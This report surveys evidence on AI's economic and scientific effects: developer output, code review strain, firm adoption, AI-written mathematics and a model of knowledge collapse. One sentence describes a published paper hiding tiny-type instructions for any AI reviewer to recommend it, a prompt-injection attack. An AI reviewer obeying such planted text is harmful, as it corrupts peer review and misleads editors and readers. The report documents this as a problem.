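*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

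| Stage of work | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to check) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Weak links would produce this pattern. Demirer and co-authors estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

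The gains shrink further once software reaches the public. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a broad rise in new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of these apps are poor or people need time to discover the good ones, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study also doesn't cover most software that firms build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

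*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap with records on 802 developers at a company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

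AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. He and co-authors prefer an estimate that compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusts for company-wide changes in the same month. On that estimate, developers produced 1.46 times as much after adopting AI. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came with further use. Two other statistical methods give average increases of about 14 and 18 percent. Neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero, although these methods may understate a gain that grows over time.

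The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But no one measured how much the extra code was worth to customers. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it did not limit spending on AI tools, so other firms would probably gain less.

### Adoption and profits

Fewer firms use AI than the publicity suggests, although the figure depends heavily on the question. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that did rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounting. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share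 was about 18 percent by the end of the year. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording rather than from a near doubling of adoption in a few months.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. Surveys of people give higher numbers than surveys of firms, and Allen cites one in which 41 percent of individuals use generative AI for work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

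AI has hardly affected profits so far. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the consultancy McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 nations for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. Only 37 percent of respondents said AI had any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. IT Brief Australia puts the previous year's figure at 39 percent. Meanwhile, the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent. Managers' own estimates of how AI affected earnings are weak evidence, and AI can bring real benefits without raising profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may pass the savings to customers.

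### Review that cannot keep up

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI review the code. Humans reviewed 89 percent of pull requests before and 68 percent afterwards, and the share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer than others to get from their first human review into the product.

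Cutting human review might be a saving if much of it was unnecessary. At this company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence on whether code that works today will be very hard to modify in three years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that work on AI, finds that human reviewers elsewhere are also leaving fewer comments per line, on both AI-written and other code.

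Hospitals and planning offices often cannot leave reviewing to another machine, as software firms can, because the law requires a person to sign. If AI drafts a building application in an hour but the office still takes six months to approve it, the applicant waits about as long for the building as before.

### Investment that takes time to pay

A new tool may do little until a firm retrains its staff and reorganises their work. In one study, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer projects use more modern technology, so firms with old systems may have to rebuild them before AI can help much.

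Such investment can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Brynjolfsson and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves 10 of them to redesigning its operations around AI for a year. The other 90 produce 10 percent less than the full staff did, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Statisticians count the redesigners' hours as labour but don't count the new way of working as output, although it may be worth a lot. If all 100 workers then produce 20 percent more than they originally did, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. That overstates the improvement, since part of the rise is the return on the earlier, uncounted work.

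The J-curve is a good reason to be patient with disappointing statistics. But people can also use it to excuse almost any failure, because a firm that is wasting its money on AI shows the same initial dip as one that is building something valuable.

### Contests that cancel out

Some gains disappear because people use AI to compete with one another. Suppose 100 people want 10 jobs, and each can now send five applications in the time one used to take. Everyone has a reason to send more, since those who don't will fall behind. If they all do, employers have five times as many applications to read for the same 10 jobs. Employers also learn less from each cover letter, because a weak candidate can now produce a competent one. Amazon has banned candidates from using AI in job interviews, saying it can't otherwise assess their skills. If other employers respond by adding rounds of interviews, applicants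 may spend more time on each job than they did before AI.

The waste may not be total. Some people will find a job that suits them better because they applied more widely, and a good engineer who writes badly may get an interview. These benefits would show up in how well workers are matched to jobs, which a count of applications doesn't measure.

Markets for attention have a similar problem. New book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined, according to research cited by Demirer and co-authors. Readers may still be better off if a few of the additional books are excellent, but much of the extra writing just competes for the same reading time.

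The $97 billion estimate may also overstate what AI is worth to everyone combined, because it adds up individual answers and some people use AI to compete with each other. A job applicant might want $98 to give up AI for a month mainly because rival applicants would keep it. If all of them gave it up together, each would lose much less.

### Automation that saves little

Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace workers but not much cheaper or better. Imagine an insurer that pays a clerk $50,000 a year to answer customers' questions and replaces the clerk with an AI system that costs $48,000 a year. The insurer saves $2,000 a year, but together the insurer and the clerk come out ahead only if the clerk finds other work that pays more than $48,000. If the new job pays $30,000, they are $18,000 a year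 worse off, even though the insurer's accounts show a saving. Customers lose too if the system misunderstands them and they spend longer on the phone.

In the MASAI trial, by contrast, AI freed nearly half of radiologists' reading time while finding more cancers, and radiologists are in short supply. The two cases differ in how much labour the machine saves for its cost, how well it does the job, and how valuable the displaced person's time is in other work.

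Automation that saves little at first may save more later, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model. The insurer's system might cost $5,000 in a few years. But lower AI prices don't always reduce what firms spend, since firms may use more AI. At He's company, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

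### Late, hidden or lost?

An optimist could accept nearly all of these figures and still argue, with some justification, that the gains are real but have not arrived yet, or that nobody is measuring them. He's company needed ten months to reach its target, and a study that stopped after three would have missed most of the gain. Khan Academy found that students did not seek out Khanmigo's help, so it has redesigned its site to start Khanmigo automatically. Better cancer detection hardly registers in GDP.

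Poor economic statistics can't explain every disappointment, though. The trials in Kenya and Tennessee measured health and learning directly, and Demirer and co-authors measured the use of new apps through ratings and downloads. Any gains missing from these studies are more likely to be late, too small to detect, or absent.

Several more years of data on the same firms and products would help show whether the gains are delayed or lost. If people only need time to discover good software, apps from 2025 should keep gaining users through 2026 and 2027. If firms only need time to reorganise, early adopters' output per worker should rise above that of similar firms by enough to cover what they spent on AI and retraining. If the gains are being lost to slow review or some other bottleneck, early adopters will keep producing more drafts and code without selling much more.

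To find hidden gains, researchers would need to measure things like patients' recovery, software failures, waiting times and the hours people spend on chores, which could improve while GDP and profits stay flat. To check for wasteful contests in hiring, they could compare the number of applications per job with how long new employees stay. Detecting low-value automation would require data on staff numbers, prices and service quality. If a firm cuts a third of its workers while its prices and service stay the same, the automation has probably brought little benefit to anyone except perhaps the firm's owners.

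Comparing early adopters with other firms is not enough to show how much AI helps, because well-run firms tend to adopt new tools early and would probably have done better anyway. A large company could avoid this problem by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first, then comparing their costs, errors and customer waiting times with those of its other offices two years later.

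## How science could produce more papers and fewer discoveries

Scientists, like programmers, can now write far more than anyone has time to check or use. Even before AI could help them write, the number of papers they published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but discoveries don't seem to have kept pace. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor called this gap the production-progress paradox and argued that AI will probably widen it.

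They use "progress" to mean better scientific understanding, like the understanding geologists gained by accepting that continents move. Earlier geologists had explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of extra papers on cooling would have led them to plate tectonics. Understanding is a narrower goal than welfare, but many gains in welfare depend on it.

### Why more papers could slow discovery

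A common explanation for the gap between papers and discoveries is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. If so, AI should help by doing some of the extra work that harder problems require. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains little, since new tools keep opening fields, such as genetics and computer science, where there are many easy discoveries to make. They suspect that the growing number of papers is itself part of the cause, in which case making papers easier to produce would make matters worse. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is over how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

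A flood of papers could do harm because scientists have limited time to read. Suppose a biologist can read 200 papers a year. If her field goes from publishing 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, the share she can read falls from 20% to 2%, so she will probably stick to famous authors and papers that others already cite. A young scientist with a strange idea can then expect few people to notice it, and has good reason to write something safer.

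Universities add to the problem by rewarding output they can count. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, said he could not get a job in modern academia because he would not seem productive enough. In biomedicine, researchers concentrate on molecules that their colleagues already consider important, since those experiments are more likely to yield a paper. The choice of what to study therefore depends heavily on past research, a pattern known as path dependence. AI could strengthen this pattern because it works best with plentiful data, which is found in areas where many people have already worked.

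AI also makes it easy to publish mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, reports errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A typical error is to test a model on the same data it was trained on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none produced a tool that doctors could use. The 600 papers come from surveys of particular topics, so they do not give an error rate for AI-based science as a whole. But peer reviewers rarely look at code, so there is little reason to think they would catch such errors elsewhere.

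Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI may improve prediction without improving understanding. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth predicted planetary motion very well. Whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, they added another small circle to its orbit. Greater accuracy alone would never have shown them that the Earth moves. Similarly, a recent AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits extremely well but had not learned the law of gravity. If scientists can get good predictions from a bad theory, they may take longer to replace it.

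How much this matters depends on the field. A farmer who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't need the forecasting model to explain the weather. The lack of an explanation may be a serious problem for a biologist looking for a new kind of drug, because a model trained on existing drugs may make poor predictions about very different ones.

### Narrower topics, larger rewards

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on what scientists work on. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it flagged about 311,000, or 0.75 percent. The model scored 0.875 against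 a sample that experts labelled by hand, where 1 would mean no missed AI papers and no false alarms.

Each year, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became research team leaders 1.37 years sooner. Because ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up new tools, Hao and colleagues also compared people with similar early careers, and the advantage in papers and citations remained. The size of the gains is less certain, since an earlier version of the study, which Kapoor and Narayanan quoted in their letter, put them at 67 percent more papers, three times the citations and team leadership four years sooner.

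The study measures how much ground papers cover with a quantity called knowledge extent. A language model converts each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Two papers on malaria vaccines land close together, and a paper on volcanic rock lands far away. The researchers draw a batch of papers at random and measure how wide an area it covers. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less ground than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of some 200 sub-fields. Popularity and funding priorities explained almost none of the uneven use of AI across topics, but the availability of data seemed to matter a lot.

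The study also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues see "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. A less worrying explanation is that AI papers often provide tools. A malaria researcher and a plant biologist may both cite AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and have no reason to cite each other. Two of the study's results fit this explanation. The work that follows from an AI paper covers a 3.46 percent wider range of subjects than the work that follows from other papers, and papers that don't cite each other are usually further apart in subject than papers that do. But some papers that don't cite each other are extremely close in subject, which suggests that some researchers are duplicating work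 without knowing it.

None of this shows that science as a whole has narrowed, although the paper's abstract says that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". The study only compares AI papers with other papers. Papers that use microscopes probably cover less of biology than papers that don't, but microscopes opened up new areas of biology. And if only 0.75 percent of papers use AI, all of them could be about a single protein while the rest covered as many topics as before. AI would narrow science only if it drew scientists away from other topics. The career rewards make that plausible, and AI's share of papers is growing fast.

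Most of the data also predate language models. The most common methods in the sample are older kinds of machine learning that find patterns in large datasets. Hao and colleagues found similar results for papers from 2023 onwards but call that analysis preliminary.

### What language models changed

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the newer tools directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To find out who was using a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and noted which words became more common. They then looked for those words in newer abstracts. Finally, they compared each author's output before and after the first sign of AI help with that of similar authors who showed none.

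Output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 percent on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, at 43 to 89 percent depending on the archive, compared with 24 to 46 percent for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Part of the benefit therefore probably goes to people who had good results but struggled to write them up in English. The study can't prove that AI caused the increase. Someone who writes eight papers in a year is more likely to have one flagged by the AI detector than someone who writes two, so a busy year can look like the effect of adopting AI.

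In the same study, papers written without AI were more likely to end up in a journal or conference if they had longer sentences and longer words. Among papers written with AI, the relationship reversed, and complex prose became a sign of weaker work. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Some reviewers may just dislike text that sounds like a chatbot, which would produce the pattern even if the research were sound. Either way, the study suggests that polished writing is no longer a good sign of careful research. If editors rely on the reputation of the author's university instead, they will hurt many of the newcomers whom language models have helped.

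There are more direct signs that people are submitting work they have not checked. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with an instruction, hidden in tiny type, for any AI reviewer to recommend it. It also reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one in 277 papers from early 2026, still well under 1 percent, cited a source that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

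But language models do not so far seem to send everyone to the same few classics, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not have predicted. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that after scientists adopted language models, they cited sources that were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less famous, and were 12 percent more likely to cite books. Records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv show a similar pattern. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, Bing users opened more books and less-cited papers than people who arrived through Google.

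This result is about what scientists cite and Hao's is about what they study, so both can be true. Suppose 1,000 researchers switch to predicting protein shapes because the data are good, and each uses a chatbot to find obscure background reading. Their reading lists would become more varied while their topics became more alike. Most of the AI in Hao's data also analyses large datasets, so it draws people to topics where such datasets exist, whereas a chatbot that searches the literature or tidies up prose is useful for almost any topic. Both effects are small, and neither study shows whether the papers contained important discoveries.

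### The mathematical results of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the language models of mid-2025. A commenter on their essay objected that the AI leaders who promise rapid progress, as Amodei does for biology, have very different future systems in mind. Events in mathematics have since strengthened that objection.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, added ten more results on long-standing problems.

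The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human checking, which has barely begun.

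OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that one. It corrected 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. Correct results can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof.

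A computer can confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. One example is OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that it released in September with a Lean proof. The problem is about the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

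More results followed in the autumn, and the evidence for them varies widely:

- On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined expressions have no efficient method of calculation. Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.
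- A day later OpenAI released nine more papers, including one on the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices, which AI systems do constantly. Its main claims have Lean proofs. Whether anyone's computer will run faster depends on how well the method works on real hardware.
- In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for a month. After its release Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the work a publicity stunt in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* and denied that it solves half of the prize problem, as its supporters claim.

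These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than help people write more papers. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than a person, posed some of the October questions, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Many of the November results share a new approach based on geometry, which suggests that AI is developing general methods as well as solving individual problems.

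Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while nobody can run a program to find out whether a drug is safe. And 722 manuscripts at once are an extreme case of the flood that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's guide to the collection runs to about 40 pages, and even specialists cannot make sense of some of the papers. Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* reports that a senior mathematician told a colleague at Monash University he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor.

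Correct proofs can even set a field back if nobody else understands them. In the 1970s the mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about structures called foliations, in papers so hard to follow, that students began to avoid the subject. Many interesting questions remained, but answering them would earn less credit. An AI system that did the same in dozens of fields in one month could drive students away on a much larger scale, even if mathematicians who relied on it lost no skill.

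### Who made the discovery?

Announcements of AI discoveries rarely make clear what people would have found without AI. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

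In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). AI may have saved a few months if the group was about to reach the same result, or years if it was stuck.

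These quarrels raise a concern about scientific progress as well as fairness. Scientists who expect a company to publish first may stop sharing unfinished work, and AI systems would then have less to build on.

### Measuring discovery

Narayanan and Kapoor base the production-progress paradox on several measures, all flawed. The table also includes a newer measure, the number of open problems solved.

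| Measure | What it shows so far | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption: whether later papers cite a paper without citing its sources | Disruptive papers are a shrinking share of the total, though their number is roughly constant | Citation habits change over time, and AlphaFold does not count as disruptive |
| Unique phrases in paper titles | Growth until the early 2000s, then stagnation | A new phrase need not contain a new idea, and chatbots can now coin phrases at will |
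| Scientists' ratings of Nobel-winning discoveries | Work from later decades seems about as important as earlier work | The ratings are opinions, and the survey stopped at the 1980s |
| Share of Nobel-winning work that was less than 20 years old | A fall from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015 | Prize committees may simply be taking longer to recognise good work |
| Gains in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy per researcher | A steep decline | Many things besides research affect these outcomes |
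| Open problems solved, with proofs that a computer has checked | A rapid rise in 2026 | It covers only mathematics and related fields, and companies choose what to publish |

The first five mostly show that science yields less for the effort put into it, but not that discoveries have become rarer. If the number of scientists grows tenfold and each makes a fifth as many discoveries, the total still doubles. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the fall relative to effort is clear, but that the trend in total progress is much less clear. A country that can run millions of AI researchers cheaply might not mind if each one discovers very little.

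Mathematicians could make the count of solved problems more informative by drawing up a list of problems, ranked by importance, before any company tries to solve them. Companies would then have to report their failures as well as their successes. Sutherland has already asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. After five years, anyone could look up how many of the solutions other people had used.

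Experimental science would need a different test. Independent laboratories could repeat a random sample of findings, half of them from studies that relied on AI. If those findings fail more often than the rest, part of the increase in output consists of unreliable results. This test would be expensive, and it would not show whether the findings mattered.

To find out whether AI is narrowing science, researchers could apply Hao's measure to all the papers in a sub-field together, whether or not they used AI, and track the result over time. If sub-fields that adopted AI quickly narrowed compared with those that adopted it slowly, that would be much stronger evidence than anything available now. The comparison would still be imperfect because the sub-fields with the most data adopt AI first, and they may have been developing differently anyway.

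## How reliance on AI could run down human knowledge

Thurston's students avoided foliations because answering the remaining questions would earn them less credit. Outside universities, AI could also weaken people's reasons for learning. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down a fault ends up with working software, and she may also learn something that helps others if she explains it on a public forum. If an AI system fixes the fault in a minute, she still gets working software but learns little that she could pass on.

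Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both. In the model, learning produces both at once, but people learn to handle their own case, because one person's addition to general knowledge is too small to affect their own results. AI that gives good advice on the particular case removes the main reason to learn. People then learn less, and general knowledge falls behind a changing world. In the worst case, called knowledge collapse, no general knowledge is left, and the AI's advice becomes useless because nobody understands enough to apply it.

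People in the model learn less because learning is no longer worth the effort to each of them individually, not because they are lazy or lose mental ability.

### How the stock of knowledge changes

Each cohort of people in the model tries to guess two numbers. One is the same for everybody and stands for general knowledge. The other differs from person to person and stands for their own situation. The stock of general knowledge is the precision with which people can estimate the shared number, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. It changes from one cohort to the next as follows:

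1/X(next) = 1/(X + λG·I·e) + Σ²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| X | Stock of general knowledge | Starts near 3.7 |
| e | Effort each person puts into learning | Each person chooses it |
| λG | General knowledge that one unit of effort produces | λG·I = 100 |
| I | Size of the group that pools what its members learn | λG·I = 100 |
| Σ² | How much the shared number drifts between cohorts | 0.2 |
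| λI | Knowledge of one's own case that one unit of effort produces | 4 |
| σ² | How much personal situations vary | 1 |
| A | Precision of the AI's advice about one's own case | 0 without AI, then 2 |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises | 1.2 |

The present cohort's learning, λG·I·e, adds to the stock. The drift, Σ², then makes part of the stock out of date, even if nobody forgets anything. This happens when new diseases or financial products appear, for example. In a subject that never changed, Σ² would be zero and the stock would never fall, however little people learned.

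A guess succeeds if it lands within one unit of the truth. With precision p, the chance of that is H(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If output requires both guesses to be right, each person's payoff is:

H(X) × H(1/σ² + λI·e + A) − e^α/α

The last term is the cost of effort. Each person chooses e to maximize the payoff, taking X as given.

### Early users gain and later ones lose

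The following example uses invented numbers to show how the model works. They are not estimates, and they do not come from the paper.

Without AI, people in the example put in effort of about 0.10. They guess the shared number correctly 94 percent of the time and their own number 76 percent of the time, so they get both right 72 percent of the time. After a deduction for effort, the payoff is 0.67, and the stock of general knowledge stays near 3.7.

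Once AI with a precision of 2 is available, people can guess their own number correctly 92 percent of the time with almost no effort, so they cut their effort by more than 99 percent.

| Cohort | General knowledge it inherits | Chance of guessing the shared number | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.7 | 94% | 0.67 |
| First with AI | 3.7 | 94% | 0.87 |
| Second | 2.1 | 85% | 0.78 |
| Third | 1.5 | 78% | 0.71 |
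| Fourth | 1.2 | 72% | 0.66 |
| Tenth | 0.5 | 52% | 0.47 |

The first cohort gains a lot because it inherits knowledge that earlier people worked for. By the fourth cohort, people are slightly worse off than if AI had never arrived, and payoffs continue to fall towards zero. Yet no one in the fourth cohort would want to give up AI, because a person without it would have to work harder with the same depleted stock of general knowledge, and their payoff would drop from 0.66 to 0.50.

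The model does not specify how long a cohort lasts. If it lasts a year, the gains from AI disappear within a few years, but if it lasts a generation, nobody alive when AI arrives will see the loss.

### How strongly people respond

The example ends in collapse partly because people cut their effort so drastically. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when α − 1 is below 1/4, collapse is a stable outcome, meaning that a community with little knowledge slides into it by itself.

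The threshold comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep the stock constant when X is close to zero. The effort needed is proportional to X². The reward for learning is proportional to H(X), which in this range is roughly proportional to the square root of X. People learn until the cost of a little more effort, e^(α−1), equals that reward, so their effort is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If that power is greater than 2, that is, if α − 1 is below 1/4, their effort shrinks faster than the effort needed as X falls. In the example the power is 2.5. Even at the threshold, people respond very strongly to the reward for learning, cutting their effort by about a third when it falls by 10 percent.

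The outcome in the example depends a lot on α. The table gives, for different values of α, the payoff people eventually settle at if they start with the stock of knowledge they had before AI.

| Precision of AI advice | Long-run payoff, α = 1.2 | Long-run payoff, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

Figures can be compared only within a column, because α also changes how burdensome effort is. With α at 2, AI with a precision of 2 still cuts effort by more than half, but people learn enough to keep general knowledge at 3.9, down from 4.4, and they end up better off. At a precision of 10, the AI's advice is right 99.9 percent of the time, and people are worse off in the long run than with no AI. So a weak response to AI protects general knowledge from moderately good advice but not from nearly perfect advice. Both columns also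 contain a level of accuracy that does more good than a higher or lower one. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, calls this a "sweet spot".

Nobody has measured how strongly people's learning responds to AI. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this the model's pivotal unknown. They expect the response to vary widely, because doctors and engineers must qualify for a licence and can be sued for mistakes, while someone fixing a spreadsheet can stop learning as soon as the spreadsheet works. The proof by Acemoglu and his co-authors applies only if people respond strongly enough or the advice becomes accurate enough, and Kallel and El Louadi criticise the popular claim that it shows AI will destroy human knowledge.

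Earlier alarms about new tools give some reason to doubt this one. Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and critics later said similar things about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi see this history as evidence against the new alarm, but they note that earlier tools mostly stored or spread people's reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

### Who else adds to general knowledge

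In the basic model, AI contributes no general knowledge. That assumption already looks too strong, given AlphaFold's protein structures and the mathematical proofs of 2026. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore extend the model so that AI produces a fixed amount of new general knowledge, which they call synthetic data, for each cohort. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it, and people may end up with much less than before.

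In the example, a small contribution makes a large difference. With AI at a precision of 2 and α at 1.2, an extra 0.4 units of general knowledge per cohort, about 4 percent of what people contributed before AI, would be enough to keep the long-run payoff at 0.67. Such a small amount is enough because an addition to general knowledge is worth far more when there is little of it. Whether AI can supply this much in a given field depends largely on whether people can check its output there as easily as they can in mathematics.

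AI could also help people share what they learn. For instance, an assistant might turn a programmer's one-off repair into a public guide, so the same effort yields more general knowledge. Acemoglu and co-authors model this in another extension, where the pool of shared learning grows exponentially as AI improves. They find that general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy rises without limit, unless the pool grows fast enough. With α at 1.2, the pool would have to grow about twelvefold for each extra unit of AI precision.

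Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out experienced people. Everyone in the model belongs to a single cohort, faces the same incentives and learns only for private benefit. Real societies have overlapping generations, including many older people whose main work is to teach and to correct mistakes. She compares them to the grandmothers who, according to anthropologists, helped humans evolve long lives by providing for their grandchildren. AI advice doesn't remove these older people's reason to work, because they weren't working to solve their own problems. Robbins points out that, mathematically, their contribution would have the same effect as synthetic data, which is to remove the zero-knowledge endpoint.

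She is right about the mathematics. In the example, if one person in ten kept learning as much as before AI, everyone else would settle at a payoff of about 0.75, which is higher than without AI. Her objection is weaker over a longer period, because today's experts learned partly by doing the routine work that AI now does. If beginners stop learning, the experts may protect general knowledge for thirty years and then retire without successors. A fuller model would need to include how people become experts.

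People also learn and share out of curiosity, professional pride and the wish to help, not just for private gain. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote an encyclopedia without pay. Public forums are therefore a reasonable place to look for signs of the decline the model predicts, although they are only a small part of how people share knowledge.

### Where the questions went

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, received 99.3 percent fewer new questions in July 2026 than at its peak in March 2014. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026.

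AI can't explain all of that decline, which began long before generative AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. In the best-known estimate of AI's own effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found in 2024 that activity fell 25 percent relative to other websites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

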